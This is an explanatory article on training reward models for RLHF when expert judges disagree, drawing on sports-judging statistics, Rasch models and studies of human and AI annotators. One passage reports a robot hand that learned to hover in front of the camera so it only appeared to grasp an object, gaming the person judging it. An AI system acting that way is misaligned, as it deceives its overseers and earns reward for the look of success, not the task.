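# Learning rewards from expert judges who systematically disagree

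## Learning a reward when only judges can say what is good

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number (the reward), and changes so that it tends to receive more next time. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody knows how to write such a scoring rule for a graceful movement, a well-written paragraph or a gripping story, so developers learn the reward from people instead. They ask people to judge samples of the system's work, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then train the system to do well on the predictions. For language models, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it helped turn raw text predictors into assistants such as OpenAI's InstructGPT.

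When only judges can say what is good, everything the system learns about quality comes from them, and they disagree. A judge may have a lapse of attention, mark everyone down, prefer plain prose to ornate, or want a compatriot to win. These causes can look the same in a table of scores, but they call for different responses. Lapses are worth averaging out, differences in taste may be worth keeping, and favouritism towards compatriots should not affect the trained system at all.

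A judge is any person or AI model whose score or comparison serves as evidence of quality, such as an Olympic official or a paid annotator. An AI model in this role is called an AI judge. A panel is the set of judges who score the same performance.

### From judgments to a trained system

Judges can give scores ("7.5 out of 10") or comparisons ("this one is better than that one"). RLHF mostly uses comparisons, partly because people find them easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reported that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

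The developer then fits a reward model, which gives any output a number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: take a language model that has already learned to represent text, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that produces one number. If the judges gave scores, the developer trains this model to predict the scores. If they gave comparisons, something has to connect a number for each output with a choice between two outputs. The standard connection is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

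P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Here r_a and r_b are the rewards of outputs a and b, and P is the chance that a judge prefers a. If r_a is 2 and r_b is 1, the difference is 1 and P is 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, using the gap in points between two players to predict the chance of a win.

Fitting the formula means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If judges picked a over b in 73 comparisons out of 100, the fitted reward for a is about 1 higher than the reward for b. Rewards of 12 and 11 would fit as well as 2 and 1, because only the difference enters the formula. Comparisons can therefore determine the difference between two outputs' rewards, but not how good either output is.

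What remains is to train the policy, the AI system whose behaviour the developer wants to improve. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually maximise

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and τ sets its weight. The penalty keeps the policy near territory where the reward model has seen examples, since the reward model is only an estimate and repeated optimisation tends to find its mistakes. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy straight to the comparisons. It rests on the same Bradley–Terry formula, so it brings along the same assumptions about judges.

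### The backflip

In the best-known early demonstration of the method, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one clip as better, the two as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The policy trained on rewards from the current reward model while the researchers refitted that model to the answers so far. They fitted several reward models and chose new pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

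OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, reports that the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. It also says that the researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a backflip that was "a lot less elegant". The researchers judged the elegance themselves rather than measuring it, and they had also supplied the comparisons, so the experiment hardly tested what happens when judges want different backflips. They explicitly allowed for faulty judgment only by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

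### What "no ground truth" means

In a second episode from the same project, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the person watching to be grasping it. The judge was wrong, and anyone could confirm this by looking from another angle. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. By contrast, the elegance of a backflip has no ground truth, because there is no way to check it independently of what judges say. Philosophers have long disputed whether taste nonetheless has a true standard, but even if it does, a developer has no way to consult it.

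Mathematics and programming mostly don't need judges, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against its tests, and the result can serve directly as the reward. Christiano and colleagues used a similar check when they trained a system to play several Atari games from human comparisons. They hid the games' scores from the system during training, then used those scores to measure how well it had learned. The backflip had no such score, so they could only publish a video of it.

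Even in fields where work can be checked, such as mathematics, correctness does not fully determine which work people prize. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, call a domain creative when editors, juries or voters, rather than compilers and proof checkers, decide what a work is worth. They gathered 317 million such judgments on 2.8 million texts and tried to predict them with programs that check the text, with those programs plus written criteria, and with a model trained on the full text and the judgments. The trained model beat the programs plus criteria even in mathematics, where 8–26% of the predictable preference, depending on the task, was not captured by any criterion they could write down. In software the range was 8–28%. They ruled out several rival explanations for this gap but did not show positively that it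 consists of tacit knowledge.

Standard reward models seem to have learned the checkable part of writing much better than the rest. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed group, contains 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. On average, four standard reward models picked the annotators' preferred text 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Three models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better, but their scores on the English pairs varied widely, at 57%, 63% and 82%.

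With no ground truth, "accuracy" in such results can only mean agreement with other judges. *Beyond Correctness* kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text by a clear margin, so its test excludes the pairs that split annotators most evenly.

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected more than 4,000 pairs of stories with verdicts from professional screenwriters, added pairs on which several AI judges agreed, and trained a reward model that reasons in words. It matched the screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, against 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry model. They then used it to train a story writer. Human evaluators preferred its stories to those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59.1% of comparisons and ranked them lower in 25.4%. This is good evidence that the pipeline works for an aesthetic target, but every figure compares some judges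 with others, and Li and colleagues caution that their reward reflects the particular annotators they employed.

### What a single score contains

It helps to write a judge's score as a sum:

score = quality + severity + favouritism + taste + strategic shift + random error

Quality is what a performance merits under the agreed standard, and it is the same for every judge. Severity is a judge's constant tendency to score every performance low or high. Favouritism raises or lowers certain performers' scores for a reason the standard excludes, such as nationality. Taste is a stable difference in what competent judges value, and the standard permits it. The strategic shift is the gap between a judge's reported score and real opinion when the judge misreports to influence the result. Judges who coordinate their shifts are colluding. Random error is the part of a score that would change if the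 same judge scored the same performance again.

Researchers who study judges use shorter versions. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, modeled a gymnastics mark as the sum of true quality, the judge's general tendency, a bonus for compatriots, a term for the compatriots' direct competitors, and error. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, modeled an annotator's score as the reward multiplied by a personal slope, plus a personal offset and error. Unlike a plain sum, the slope accounts for judges who stretch or squeeze the scale.

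The data show only the total score, which combines quality with the judge's bias and random error. A score of 8.0 might reflect a quality of 7.5 and a judge who is half a point generous, or a quality of 8.5 and a judge who is half a point harsh. Scoring one performance repeatedly helps reveal random error, and a long record helps reveal which judges are harsher than their colleagues. But if every performance were one point better and every judge were one point harsher, no score would change.

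Taste and favouritism are even harder to separate. Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, studied figure skating, where judges give higher marks to skaters from their own country. They point out that one cannot infer the cause of this premium from its size. The judge may want the compatriot to win, or the two may have grown up with the same idea of good skating. The judge may also know the compatriot's ability better, since a cautious judge marks down performers whose level is uncertain.

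The measure of quality has to come from the panel. Gymnastics officials can establish a "control score" by reviewing video after the event, but Heiniger and Mercier had too few of these and used the median of the panel's marks instead. They concede that a judge whom their method flags as biased may just have disagreed with the others.

The sum also assumes that the judge has an opinion to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have none, especially on abstract or value-laden questions, and answer because the task requires it. When they removed the least consistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. A change that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that careless answers cancel out. It shows that the choice of whom to count can decide the verdict,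 but it does not prove that the remaining annotators were right.

### Five judges, three performances

A small invented panel shows the difficulty. Judges A to E score performances X, Y and Z out of 10:

| Judge | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| B | 8.2 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| C | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| D | 5.0 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| E | 5.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 |

A and B differ by at most 0.2 points, which could easily be random error. C scores each of the three performances exactly 1.5 points lower than A does, so C looks like the harshest judge on the panel but ranks and spaces the performances the same way as A. If they were asked to compare performances instead of scoring them, A and C would give identical answers.

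D and E reverse the order. They may value something that Z has and X lacks, which the standard leaves them free to do. They may also favour Z as a compatriot, or have agreed beforehand to raise Z's scores and lower X's. Or A, B and C could be the ones with a favourite, even though they are the majority. We can't tell from the fifteen scores which explanation is right. If D and E have a different taste, deleting their scores discards information about quality as some experts see it. But if they are colluding, keeping their scores trains the policy toward whatever they agreed to promote.

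Plain Bradley–Terry includes only two of the six terms, quality and random error. Liu and colleagues note that the usual formula implicitly gives all annotators the same underlying preferences. On this panel, three of the five judges prefer X to Z. Fitting the model to those five choices alone puts the reward of X about 0.4 above that of Z, which means any judge, asked again, would be predicted to pick X 60% of the time. Yet every judge put X and Z at least two points apart. If those opinions are stable, A would choose X nearly every time and D almost never, so the 60% prediction would be wrong for both.

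### Why look at sport

Judged sports are useful because many experts score the same performance, the records often identify who gave which mark, and a judge's nationality suggests whose success the judge might want. Liu and Shen had 206,983 scores that 620 judges gave to 23,254 skating performances between 2016 and 2026, after the sport's governing body had ended anonymous judging. At some competitions officials draw the panel or the starting order by lot, which gives researchers something close to an experiment. Heiniger and Mercier had marks from panels of four to nine judges at 21 gymnastics competitions, including nearly 47,000 marks for men's artistic gymnastics. Reward models are typically trained with much less information. Raj observes that the usual fit pools all annotators and drops the record of who gave which judgment, so it cannot distinguish a harsh judge from a poor performance.

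Judging sport leaves less room for taste than judging writing or art, which limits how far its lessons apply. Gymnastics judges deduct points under a detailed rule book. In skating, a separate technical panel identifies each jump and spin and sets its base value, which then enters every judge's total. A panel of literary critics would therefore probably disagree more than a panel of skating judges, and for more legitimate reasons.

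The larger difference is that a contest uses its scores once, to pick a winner from finished performances, while training uses the reward model repeatedly, each time shifting the policy a little toward whatever scored well. A bias of a tenth of a point may never change who wins a medal, but if a reward model has the same bias, training can keep pushing the policy toward whatever the bias favors.

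## Random error and what averaging removes

A judge who scores the same routine twice will often give two different marks. This kind of disagreement isn't worth preserving, and a developer who pays for nine judgments of an output instead of one is mostly paying to average it out. The extra eight judgments help more when the judges' errors are independent than when the judges tend to err in the same direction on the same output.

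### Scoring the same thing twice

The direct way to measure random error is to have a judge score the same performance twice. The performance's quality and the judge's severity and taste affect both scores equally, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the difference between two random errors. That difference has twice the variance (the average squared deviation from the mean) of a single error, so half the average squared difference gives the error variance. Suppose a judge rescores five routines and changes the marks by 0.2, −0.4, 0.6, 0 and −0.2. The squared changes average 0.12, so the error variance is 0.06 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 0.24.

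People remember their earlier answers, so researchers have to hide repeated questions among other items or wait a few weeks. AI judges are easier to test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models twice which of two research proposals an expert would prefer. On average, the stated probability moved by 4 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and by 19 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, it moved by 16 points when the proposals came in the same order and by 25 when the order was reversed. The larger change suggests a bias toward one position, which repeating the question in the same order would not average out.

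Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, compares random error with the other reasons scores vary. If every judge scores every performance more than once, the total variance splits into four parts:

variance of scores = performance + judge + interaction + residual

The performance part reflects differences in average score between performances, and the judge part reflects differences in severity between judges. The interaction is a judge's stable departure from what those two averages predict, such as always scoring one skater higher than expected. It includes taste, favouritism and strategic scoring. The residual is random error.

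One score from each judge for each performance is not enough to separate the interaction from the residual. In the invented panel of judges A to E, differences between the performances' averages account for 3% of the variation, differences between the judges' averages for 22%, and interaction and residual together for the other 75%. If D and E scored the performances again and still put Z far above X, most of that 75% would be interaction. If their rankings changed, more of it would be random error.

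The split also shows what extra judgments are worth. When n judges each score everything r times, the error in comparing two performances' averages depends on

interaction / n + residual / (n × r)

Repeated judgments shrink only the second term. Asking one AI judge the same question ten times therefore reduces its random error but doesn't change its systematic preferences.

### What an agreement coefficient reports

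Many annotation projects collect no repeats and publish an agreement coefficient instead. A common one is Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For numerical scores, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two judges' scores for the same item. The chance figure is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, regardless of item. An alpha of 1 means the judges agreed exactly on every item, and 0 means two scores for the same item are no closer than two scores picked at random.

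The five invented judges have an alpha of −0.13, slightly worse than chance. Judges A and C rank the three performances in the same order, with the same gaps between scores, but alpha for those two alone is only 0.27 because this version of alpha counts C's harshness as disagreement.

Low agreement can come from random choices or from consistent but opposed preferences. Suppose a large panel chooses between pairs of poems, one plain and one ornate. If every judge tosses a coin, two judges will agree about half the time. If half the judges always choose the plain poem and half always choose the ornate one, two judges picked at random will also agree about half the time. Alpha will be near zero in both cases. The two panels can be distinguished only by asking the judges to choose again between the same pairs. The coin-tossers will match their own earlier answers about half the time, and the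 other judges will always match theirs. A developer who saw only alpha might replace the second panel with more careful annotators, but this would not raise agreement, because carelessness did not cause the disagreement.

### How far a larger panel helps

Suppose each judge's score misses the true quality by an error with variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation c. The sum of n errors has variance n·s² from the individual errors, plus c·s² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of judges. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

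variance of the mean = s² × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

If each judge's error has a standard deviation of s = 0.5 and the errors are independent (c = 0), the average of nine judges has an error with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the correlation between judges' errors is c = 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.31, which is larger than three independent judges would give. Using ninety judges would only reduce it to 0.28, because the variance of the average never falls below c·s², which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.27.

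"Error" here means any difference between a score and quality, including mistakes that a judge would repeat. Judges who sit together, watch the gymnasts in the same order and know the same names have many chances to make the same mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018) lists several that earlier researchers found. Judges of the still rings misjudge positions depending on their viewing angle. A gymnast gets better marks when performing last than first, and a good routine tends to raise the next gymnast's marks. Judges who can see their colleagues' marks shift their own toward them. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object is an extreme case, since any number of judges watching through the same camera could have been fooled.

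Shared errors are also hard to notice because they move all the marks together. The spread of marks within the panel reflects only the errors that judges do not share, which have variance s²(1 − c). In the example with c = 0.3, the marks would have a standard deviation of about 0.42. Someone who assumed independence would divide this by 3, the square root of nine, and report an uncertainty of 0.14 for the average, when the correct value is 0.31.

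Fitting a reward model is a kind of averaging. Even if only one judge sees each output, the model is fitted to thousands of similar outputs, so the judges' independent errors largely cancel. But if most judges mistake length for thoroughness, the model will learn to reward length, and more data from the same judges won't correct it.

### Gymnastics judges against their colleagues

Mercier and Heiniger wrote *Judging the Judges* as a companion to their study of national bias, while developing a program that the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) uses to evaluate its judges. They had about 118,000 execution marks, on a scale from 0 to 10, for 18,461 performances in the 2013–2016 Olympic cycle. A typical artistic gymnastics panel had five ordinary judges and two "reference judges" whom the FIG had picked.

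As in the bias study, they took the median of all available marks as each performance's control score, c (not the correlation in the averaging formula), and treated a judge's distance from it as that judge's error. They then measured how widely the errors spread at each level of performance. Judges differed a good deal over poor routines and very little over excellent ones, and this curve described the standard deviation:

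σ(c) = max(α + β·exp(γc), 0.05)

They estimated α, β and γ from the data. The floor of 0.05 stops the curve from reaching zero for future performances better than any in the data. In artistic gymnastics, the curve typically differed from the measured standard deviations by 0.015 points, far less than the smallest deduction a judge can make.

The variance fell almost linearly as performances improved. This may be because each fault gives the judges another chance to miss or misjudge a deduction. But the researchers were surprised to find almost the same pattern in artistry marks for acrobatic and aerobic gymnastics. If weak essays are also harder to score consistently than strong ones, a developer fitting a reward model should give less weight to the scores of weak essays.

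To compare judges fairly, Mercier and Heiniger divided each error by the spread expected at that level:

marking score = (judge's mark − c) / σ(c)

A marking score is a judge's error divided by the expected spread for that routine. Giving 5.3 to a routine worth 5.0 and giving 9.9 to a routine worth 9.6 are both errors of 0.3, but if the expected spread were 0.3 for the first routine and 0.1 for the second, the marking scores would be 1 and 3. A judge's overall marking score is the square root of the average squared marking score. It is 0 for a perfect judge and about 1 for a typical one.

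Some apparatus proved harder to judge than others. Judges made larger errors on pommel horse than on vault or floor exercise, and larger errors in tumbling than in individual trampoline. The researchers therefore fitted a separate curve for each apparatus, so that a score of 1 means "average" on all of them. These separate curves would hide it if pommel horse judges were simply less competent, but the FIG considered that highly unlikely.

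The program also flags a mark whose error is more than twice what is usual for that judge at that level of performance, so the limit is stricter for precise judges than for erratic ones. It flags about 5% of marks, and Mercier and Heiniger warn that a flagged mark may be an honest mistake.

All these measures treat the median as the truth. The median has some random error, but over hundreds of performances this hardly affects which judges look accurate. Errors that judges share are a bigger problem. If six of seven judges miss a fault, the median doesn't reflect it, and the program penalises the judge who saw it. The marking score can therefore show which judges differ most from their colleagues, but not how far the whole panel departs from the rule book.

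Gymnastics has video review as a partial check, but Mercier and Heiniger point out that the reviewers may be friends of the judges and may know what marks they gave. The hand-picked reference judges were not a better standard in artistic gymnastics, where their marking scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the ordinary judges. The researchers advised the FIG to stop giving reference judges extra power.

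The median works even less well where the standard leaves room for taste. D and E are the least accurate judges when measured against the invented panel's medians. If two more judges who shared their opinions joined the panel, the medians would shift without anyone changing a score, and A, B and C would become the inaccurate ones.

### Experts judging research proposals

In AI safety research, experts must often judge work that nobody can yet check. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

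Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 classify the main causes of 129 disagreements from summaries of the recorded discussions:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
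| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| The text confused both researchers | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question it was written for | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings are the clearest case of random error. When judges weigh importance and novelty differently, their disagreement is closer to a difference in taste. Disagreements about what the facts will turn out to be are neither random error nor taste, because an experiment might settle them.

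After discussion, agreement rose from 59% to 68% among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, but it did not improve over all judgments, where it was 49% afterwards. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher only with the pair who had discussed the same proposals separately, so that partners' influence on each other would not inflate these figures. Averaging two partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, no better than one confident researcher alone. Each percentage is based on only 44 to 70 comparisons, so the apparent advantage of discussion over averaging could be due to chance.

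For the final test, they kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time. The 19 AI models scored between 41% and 60%, with Fable 5 the highest. Guessing on 92 pairs has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so even the best score is only narrowly distinguishable from chance.

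The gap between models and people is less certain than these figures suggest. Four proposals each appear in ten pairs, and on the 52 pairs that include none of them, human agreement falls to about 70% while Fable 5 scores 62%. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could talk to each other and the models could not. An author agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

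If experts disagree only because of random error, a model can predict their labels more accurately than the 77% rate at which they agree with each other. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is q² + (1 − q)². For this to equal 0.77, q must be about 0.87. A model that always picked the better proposal would then match the labels about 87% of the time. The maximum accuracy may be higher still, because the labels came from strongly confident researchers and the scores used to check them did not.

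If experts differ in taste, the limit depends on whether the model is told whose taste to predict. In the main version of their test, Baig and colleagues asked models to predict a particular researcher's preference. One researcher labeled 38 of the 92 pairs, so a model could gain a lot by learning that person's habits. When given examples of the researchers' earlier judgments, models often relied on simple cues such as which techniques a researcher liked. Adding examples to the scoring instructions raised Moonshot's Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Claude Opus 5 from 51% to 41%.

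Shared mistakes, by contrast, increase agreement among experts. If most experts overrate the same kind of proposal, a model that judges those proposals correctly loses points on any test scored by agreement with the experts, so the test can't distinguish that model from a bad one.

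## Severity, use of the scale and halo

Judge C in the invented panel is harsher than judge A but ranks the performances in the same order, with the same gaps between their scores. A developer can correct a difference like this without deciding whose taste is right, and it cancels out when judges only compare performances with one another.

Severity matters when judges score different performances. Suppose C scores only X and gives it 6.5, while A scores only Y and gives it 7.5. Y looks a point better, although both judges would have preferred X. Many annotation projects divide the work this way because paying every judge to score every output is expensive. If the harsher judges happen to get most of the poems, a reward model trained on the raw scores will learn to score poems lower than other texts.

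### The many-facet Rasch model

Examination boards have long faced the same problem, and they usually handle it with the many-facet Rasch model. Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960 for tests with right and wrong answers, and John Linacre later extended it to judges. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) explains the aim with a diving competition, where officials want to find the most skilled diver regardless of which dives each diver performed and which judges marked them.

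The model predicts how likely a judge is to give one score rather than the score just below it:

log( P(score k+1) / P(score k) ) = quality − severity − criterion difficulty − threshold_k

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. Quality is a property of the performance, while severity is a property of the judge and lowers the odds of the higher score for every performance that judge sees. Criterion difficulty is included because high marks may be harder to earn for originality than for spelling. The threshold measures the difficulty of the step between two neighbouring scores, which is usually greater from 9 to 10 than from 6 to 7.

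If a performance has a quality of 2.0, the judge a severity of 0.5, the criterion a difficulty of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the right side of the equation is 0.7. The odds of the higher of the two scores are then exp(0.7), or about 2, so the judge is about twice as likely to give it as the lower one. For a judge who is one logit harsher, the right side is −0.3 and the odds are 0.74, so the lower score is more likely.

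In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds that a beats b are r_a − r_b. The Rasch model has the same form, but it compares a performance with the combined difficulty set by the judge, the criterion and the step instead of with another performance.

The formula again uses only differences, so analysts have to choose a zero point, often by setting the average severity to zero. A judge with a severity of 0.5 is then half a logit harsher than the average judge in the data, who may also be too harsh.

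### Linking the judges

The data must also connect the judges. If A and C both score the same performance, the gap between their scores gives an estimate of their relative severity, which then applies to everything else they score. The connection can be indirect, with A and B sharing one performance and B and C sharing another. But if one panel scores only boys and another scores only girls, lower marks for the boys could mean that they performed worse or that their judges were harsher. Linacre (1997) explains in *Judging Plans and Facets* that an analyst can raise or lower every estimate in one unconnected group by the same amount without changing how well the model fits.

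Linking judges can take relatively few ratings. Linacre describes a plan in which 32 people write three essays each and 12 judges share the marking. Three different judges mark each person's essays, one essay each, so the writers link the judges. This takes 96ratings, compared with 1,152 if every judge marked every essay. The plan works only if a person's ability is the same in all three essays, and its estimates are less precise than those from complete data. When most performances will get a single score, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend also giving all the judges one common set to score.

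If a developer discovers after collecting the ratings that the judges are unlinked, the developer can connect them only by making an assumption. If the developer assigned outputs to judges at random, it is reasonable to assume that each group of judges saw equally good work on average.

Linacre and his co-authors tried the model on a certifying examination for laboratory technicians who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen trained judges marked 287 candidates on 15 tasks, from 0 to 3 points each, with three judges per candidate. The harshest and most lenient judges were 0.86 logits apart. One candidate with 25 points out of 45 had a slightly higher estimated ability than another with 33, because the first had harsher judges. If the pass mark had been 30, the first candidate would have failed on raw scores and the second would have passed. The two estimates were 0.43 and 0.41 logits,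 with standard errors of roughly 0.27, so they are too close to tell apart. Such large discrepancies between raw scores and corrected estimates were unusual, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.976.

### Use of the scale

Two judges who are equally severe on average can still use the scale differently. One may stay between 5 and 7 while the other ranges from 2 to 9. When a developer averages their scores, the second judge has more influence on the ranking only because that judge's scores are more spread out.

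The Rasch model can account for differences in how judges use the scale by giving each judge a separate set of thresholds. For a judge who avoids the ends of the scale, the thresholds for the extreme scores lie further out. In the technicians' examination, separate thresholds made almost no difference to the candidates' rankings, which correlated at 0.998 with those from shared thresholds. However, the judges' estimated severities spread about twice as widely. Linacre and colleagues considered shared thresholds good enough for practical purposes, partly because separate ones have to be estimated for every new judge.

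Those judges were thoroughly trained, unlike many paid annotators. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) fitted the model to ratings that OpenAI collected for its early work on summarizing with human feedback. Fifteen judges scored news summaries from 19 sources, including various trained policies and human writers, from 1 to 7 on four criteria. Most had severities near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three tended to be harsh. One of the harsh judges also favored the middle of the scale.

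The correction changed which policies looked best. A policy trained on reference summaries had a higher raw average than the policies trained on human feedback. One of those policies overtook it in an analysis without judge terms, and adding judge terms changed the ranking further. The new ranking may not be right, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the statistical model separately for each policy. Comparing policies therefore assumes that the panel as a whole was equally harsh with all of them.

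### How far to trust an estimated offset

A severity estimate based on only a few scores partly reflects random error. Suppose a judge's scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, average 12 points higher than the quality of the outputs would predict. The judge is almost certainly generous if that average comes from 500 outputs, but the difference could easily be random error if it comes from only three.

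Statisticians deal with this by partial pooling, which moves each judge's estimate toward the average of all judges. If the average offset is zero, the rule is

corrected offset = estimated offset × t² / (t² + V)

where t² is the variance of the true offsets between judges and V is the sampling variance of this judge's estimate. If single scores scatter around a judge's own level with a standard deviation of 20, the average of eight scores has V = 400 / 8 = 50. With t² = 150, the multiplier is 150 / 200 = 0.75, and the estimated offset of 12 becomes 9. With only two scores, V would be 200 and the corrected offset about 5. With eighty, V would be 5 and the corrected offset 11.6.

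The multiplier is the best compromise between two errors. If w is the share of the estimate that the analyst keeps, the expected squared error is

w²·V + (1 − w)²·t²

The first term is the error from keeping noise in the estimate, and the second is the error from discarding part of a real difference. In the example, keeping the whole estimate (w = 1) gives an expected squared error of 50, ignoring it (w = 0) gives 150, and w = 0.75 gives the minimum, 37.5. The analyst can estimate t² by subtracting the average V from the variance of the judges' estimated offsets.

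### Correcting 1,394 judges

PEBS, the method in which Raj gives every judge a personal offset and slope, applies this rule to both. Raj tested it on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries talked with language models and rated the answers from 0 to 100. After training a reward model on everyone's pooled preferences, Raj fitted a line for each of 1,394 judges that converts the model's reward into the score this judge would probably give, then moved each line toward the average one. The typical error in predicting ratings that the lines had not been fitted to was as follows:

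| Method | Error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Reward model without adjustment | 27.13 |
| One line for all judges | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each judge | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with partial pooling | 23.33 |

PEBS therefore reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using one line for everybody. Most of that reduction came simply from using separate lines, and the remaining error of 23 points is large.

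Much of the gain is also unrelated to the quality of the answers. Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and a gain of this kind appeared even after Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information. A judge whose ratings average 80 will probably give something near 80 next time, whatever the answer. Correcting the slopes added about one percentage point, and only that gain required meaningful rewards.

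PEBS did not improve predictions of which of two answers a judge would prefer. Accuracy was 0.6834 with and without it. Raj proves that the two figures had to match, because adding the same offset to both predictions or multiplying both by the same positive slope can't change which is higher. One judge's slope was slightly negative, which would reverse that judge's predicted preferences, but overall accuracy was still the same to four digits.

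This kind of correction therefore can't make predicted choices more accurate for a developer who collects only comparisons, each made by a single judge. It can matter when training uses the size of the rewards. In a small test of policy training, the corrected reward did not collapse, while the uncorrected one did.

The method did worse than one shared line with around three ratings per judge, and better with five or more. It also pulls the estimates for judges with few ratings hardest toward the average, and Raj warns that this could erase real differences if people from underrepresented groups have few ratings. Replacing personal estimates with demographic ones would not help. Of six characteristics, including age, education and region, only gender was reliably related to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

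Linking participants' ratings is a weak point in PRISM. Participants rated answers in their own conversations rather than a shared set, so only the reward model can put their ratings on a common scale. If the model underrates the kind of answer one participant tends to get, that participant will look generous.

In another test, PEBS made predictions much worse with some base models. The dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its judges, so Raj treated its five scoring criteria as if they were five judges. PEBS reduced the error in predicting coherence scores by 42% with a reward model built on Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% with Meta's Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The last two reward models gave nearly the same prediction to every text, which leaves little variation for a slope to rescale, though Raj does not claim to have established the cause. Even on PRISM,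 a rival method that sorts people into learned types reduced the error more than PEBS did under a stricter test, by 8.13% against 5.88%.

### AI judges of essays

Severity is much easier to study in AI judges, because a researcher can have every judge score every item several times. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this with 12 models from four developers, with the hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. The models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays. The 110,571 scoring calls cost about $460.

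On ENEM's scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient AI judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 below, a range of 219 points. All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to a judge's scores, or subtracting one, doesn't change their correlation with the human scores, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would learn nothing about its severity. For the English essays, pairs of trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the AI judges spanned 15–33%.

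An AI judge's severity can also change when its developer releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and in all five, the scores differed by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor. Anyone who switched versions while collecting scores could mistake such a jump for a change in the essays. One precaution is to have each new version score the same set of essays. Twenty essays would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change, of 19 points, would take about a hundred.

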